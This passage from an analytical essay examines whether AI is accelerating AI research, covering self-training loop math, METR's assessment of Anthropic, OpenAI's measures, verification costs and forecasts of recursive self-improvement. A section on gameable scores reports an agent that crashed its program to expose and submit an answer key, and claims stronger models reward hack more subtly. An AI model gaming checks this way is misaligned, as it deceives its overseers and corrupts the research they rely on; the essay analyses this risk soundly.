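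The constant loop would raise r. Suppose r is 0.8 for all other research, so that by Eth and Davidson's formula each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If every doubling from that research comes with another from self-training, and the extra doublings don't make the research ones harder to find, r becomes 1.6 and each doubling takes 23% less time than the last. But this requires the rounds of self-training to speed up along with the research. If a round always takes a month, the loop contributes one doubling a month and no acceleration. A forecaster would therefore need to know how long each round takes as well as how much it gains.

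The mixed loop shows why it is useful to break down the first gain by source. It is behind the halving loop after three rounds but well ahead after ten. Most of the language and image experiments in earlier sections stopped after one to three rounds, too early to tell such loops apart by their scores alone. An ablation after the first round could show that a sixth of the gain comes from a source that might last, or that an impressive first gain, such as the one in Apple's experiment, comes largely from something that works only once.

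Real loops have shown both patterns, shrinking gains and growing ones. Each of the chart model's gains on StructT2IBench was slightly less than half the previous one, while the small models that learned copying and reverse addition progressed by larger steps as they improved. A forecaster who applies the second pattern to AI research assumes that research also offers a steady supply of slightly harder problems and a way to keep errors rare.

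Benchmark scores can't go directly into these models either, because whether gains appear to shrink depends on the unit of measurement. Ord raises this problem for measures of AI capability in general. Suppose a model's accuracy on single steps rises over three rounds from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains halve each time, but the average number of steps per error doubles, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. On a task that needs 20 correct steps in a row, the success rate rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%, so the second and third rounds each add about twice as much as the first. If AI research consists mostly of such long tasks, a loop that appears to be levelling off on a benchmark could still be speeding up research.

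## Evidence from AI companies, and whether research can be graded

AI companies can observe the research loop directly because they have new models before anyone else and know how their own researchers use them. Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements in 2026. The main outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic showed METR a large amount of internal data.

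### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. On its website, METR discloses similar help from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews.

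Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) dropped that qualification and made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The published evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores grew before and after October 2025:

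| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would be no surprise |

The third row matters more than the second. An index like this has no natural unit, so the analyst must assume how much harder one task is than another. If the tasks that only the newest models can do are only slightly harder than the older tasks, the same results imply slower progress. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow just before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. But the scores of the newest unreleased models made a lasting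 change look more plausible than a single jump.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It judged that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Neither the doubling nor the 80% separates the effect of better training data from that of faster coding. A model raises AECI both by writing or grading training examples and by helping engineers finish experiments sooner. METR may have been able to distinguish these effects, because it saw separate figures for the first stage of training, for reinforcement learning and for the compute spent on each subject. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating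 AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redacted material included METR's reasons for crediting AI.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check. Even without them, the case would not be conclusive, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders.

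Their opinion was less cautious than the company's public one. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In a separate METR review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

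### What a doubling implies for researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster the researchers must be working. Growth in AI capability comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If each accounted for half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms accounted for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

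Better algorithms in turn require labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Such an increase is like each researcher doing ten days of work in one, not like hiring ten times as many staff.

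The answer depends heavily on the starting number. With equal shares for compute and algorithms, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that labour grew 2.6 times, and its high figure of 3 implies that it grew 25 times.

Anthropic's staff gave an answer similar to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it showed little, partly because its sample was small and its questions coarse. METR's own research had also found that people are poor at judging such speedups.

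Code output gives a third estimate. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research per person under every standard model tried, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For instance, the gain is 2.8 times under Cotra's square-root rule if coding counts for half of the job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

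All of these numbers are for people working with AI, so they are compatible with a research loop in which AI is only a very good tool.

### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a figure quoted in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort in mid-August for every workday of human labour.

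A follow-up in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much researchers use agents, what that use costs compared with human labour, and how researchers spend their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' views on AI. For outputs, OpenAI tracks lines of code changed, the number of experiments, and an index called OpenAI ECI, presumably modelled on Epoch's.

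Only that index measures the models that come out of the research. The other measures could rise while models improved no faster than before, for example if agents mainly ran experiments that nobody had previously thought worth running. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. But an index of finished models also includes the effects of more compute, more staff and better data, so it can't show on its own what the agents contributed.

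### Does a better model make a better successor?

If AI had doubled the pace of research once and then stopped helping more, AECI would rise in a straight line at twice the old slope. If the gains compounded, the line would bend upwards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 in the year after. The following year it would rise by another 19 after a one-time doubling, or by perhaps 30 with compounding. We can't tell these cases apart from one fast year, especially when the estimate of that year's pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

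Cotra offers an indirect argument for compounding. Ideas get harder to find, so holding a faster pace takes more and more labour, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before. If the faster pace held for a year, AI's contribution probably grew during that year. This is reasonable, but better models are only one possible reason for that growth. Employees could also have run more copies of the same model or learned to use it better.

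A direct test would give last year's model to one research team and this year's to another, with the same time and computing budget, and compare the models they produce. The chart-drawing experiment included a small version of this test, in which letting the improved model prepare the next round of data brought little or no benefit. At the scale of a leading company, the test would require funding a second research programme and deliberately giving it the weaker model.

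Narrower tests are feasible. Anthropic has each new model try to make the same piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's original speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times that speed in April 2026. The gain rose from 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in less than a year, on a task that is part of building the next model. Among the companies' figures, this is the clearest evidence that a newer model is better at making an improvement. But each model started from the same code, so the result doesn't show what happens when one model's improvement becomes the next one's starting point. Code already used in large training runs probably also has much less room for speedup.

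In AIDE², which the company Weco presented in July 2026, one agent rewrites the code of another. If the rewritten agent scores higher, the rewriter has done its job well. Showing that the gains compound would require the rewritten agent to take over the rewriting and do it better than its predecessor, from the same starting code and with the same budget. Without that comparison, a series of rising scores could come from a single unchanged rewriter that keeps finding improvements.

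Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* grades models on how well they do language-model research on their own, and compares their results with published work, humans and frontier models. It draws on a field that includes architecture, algorithms and training data selection. If scores rose steadily from one generation to the next, that would be good evidence that newer models are better researchers, at least on research that a benchmark can score.

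### What researchers can check, and at what cost

The self-training loops that lasted longest had nearly error-free training data and a supply of problems slightly beyond the model's reach. AI research offers both in some places. The times below are rough guesses:

| Claimed improvement | How to check it | Time | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Run the old and new versions | Minutes to hours | The new code skips something that matters |
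| Higher benchmark score | Run the benchmark | Hours | Leaked answers, formatting, luck |
| Better training method | Train models with and without it | Days to weeks | The gain vanishes in larger models |
| Better research direction | Pursue it, and its rivals too | Months to years | Nobody funds the rivals, so there is nothing to compare |

The first row is close to ideal for a self-training loop, since each faster program becomes a harder target for the next attempt. The last row hardly supports a loop. If a company pursued 20 directions at once and could judge each after six months, it would get only 40 judgments a year, while Apple's self-distillation experiment used more than 10,000 problems for a single round.

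Checking also gets more expensive as improvements get smaller. Suppose a model's benchmark score has a standard deviation of one point across training runs that differ only in their random seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16 runs with the change and 16 without. A half-point improvement needs four times as many. Automating the coding doesn't make these runs cheaper, because the cost is mostly computing power.

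When experiments take less work, people are also encouraged to try weaker ideas. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Suppose a test passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of useless ones. If a team tries 1,000 ideas and 10% are good, it keeps 80 good ones and 45 useless ones. If agents let it try 10,000 ideas but only 2% are good, it keeps 160 good ones and 490 useless ones. The team has run ten times as many experiments to find twice as many improvements, and about three quarters of the ideas it keeps are useless.

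A second, independent test of everything the team kept would largely fix this, leaving 128 good ideas and about 25 useless ones. It would take only 650 more experiments. So luck is a manageable problem for automated research if someone plans for repeat tests. Errors that the test makes every time are harder to fix.

### Scores that agents can game

Reward hacking is a risk with research agents too. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that deliberately crashed its own program so that the error messages would reveal the answer key, which it then submitted. Nobody had taught it the trick, and the researchers found out only by reading its logs. According to the essay, stronger models reward hack more often and in subtler ways.

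If that holds generally, it undermines an assumption behind most calculations about self-training, that a verifier's error rates stay fixed while the model improves. Suppose one candidate improvement in ten is real, and a test passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the fakes. Two thirds of what it accepts is then real. If a stronger model learns to get 30% of the fakes through, the real share drops to a quarter, even though the test hasn't changed. Repeating the test doesn't help, because it has the same blind spot each time.

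Training on the accepted results would then teach the model the trick, as it taught image models to draw floating objects. Research has checks comparable to the contact check that helped there, such as keeping a second set of test problems that the agent can't access, or training a larger model to see whether the gain persists. These checks are slower and more expensive than computing the score they protect.

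Letting agents review their own work is cheaper, but it may not work well. The chart model's inspector got no better at catching real errors, and a research agent has the harder job of judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Among the published figures, this is the best evidence that progress continues on tasks without clear specifications. Its strength depends on who decided what counted as success, because a lenient judge can also produce a rise like this. Tom's Hardware also points out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

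Outside evaluators have a related difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and getting harder to measure. Once models pass nearly everything on a test, the test no longer separates good researchers from better ones, so someone has to write harder tasks and measure how long people take to do them.

### Why forecasters disagree

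In a November 2026 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He had previously thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Similar progress in AI development would require the conditions that made it possible in mathematics, where a program can check a finished proof and there was a large stock of open problems. Much of AI engineering meets these conditions, though choosing what to work on does not. But AI made its advances in mathematics largely on problems that people had already chosen, and a company can likewise tell its agents to raise a score without asking them to judge what is worth working on.

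The analogy is weaker when it comes to the computing power needed for checking. Checking a proof in Lean takes much less computing power than finding it, whereas testing a training method means training models. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, Patel's argument is strong. If they often don't, agents will produce candidate methods far faster than anyone can test them.

Others share Patel's expectation of rapid automation. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation of METR's result leaves less than a year. Both forecasts hold only if checks on research keep working as people withdraw from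 it. Mowshowitz relies partly on METR, which found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That finding deserves some weight because METR saw the data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

In a November debate, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which implies an even chance of waiting another fourteen years or more. Such a wide spread makes sense if nobody knows whether the work that can't be checked quickly is a small part of research or most of it.

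Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, argues that friction makes self-improvement lossy, meaning that part of every gain is lost between an idea and the next model. Suppose an improvement has to survive a small test, a large training run, integration with everybody else's changes, and release. If it keeps 80% of its value at each step, about 41% of the gain reaches the next model. Friction alone doesn't rule out explosive growth, because the loop can still grow if each gain helps enough with the next one. Better verification would reduce the losses at the first two steps but do little for the other two.

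*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, names "data and compute bottlenecks" among the obstacles. The data argument assumes that models can't generate enough useful training data for the skills they lack. AlphaGo Zero and the theorem provers are counterexamples for skills with a good check. The argument looks sound where no check exists, given R-Zero's worsening labels. Data for research judgement would therefore be scarce because there are too few ways to grade that judgement.

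METR's result has reasonably moved the debate towards faster timelines. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. But a company limited by verification would also show rapid gains on an index of well-specified tasks. A more informative measure would be how often researchers overturn an agent's conclusions when they repeat its experiments, and whether that rate falls with each new model.
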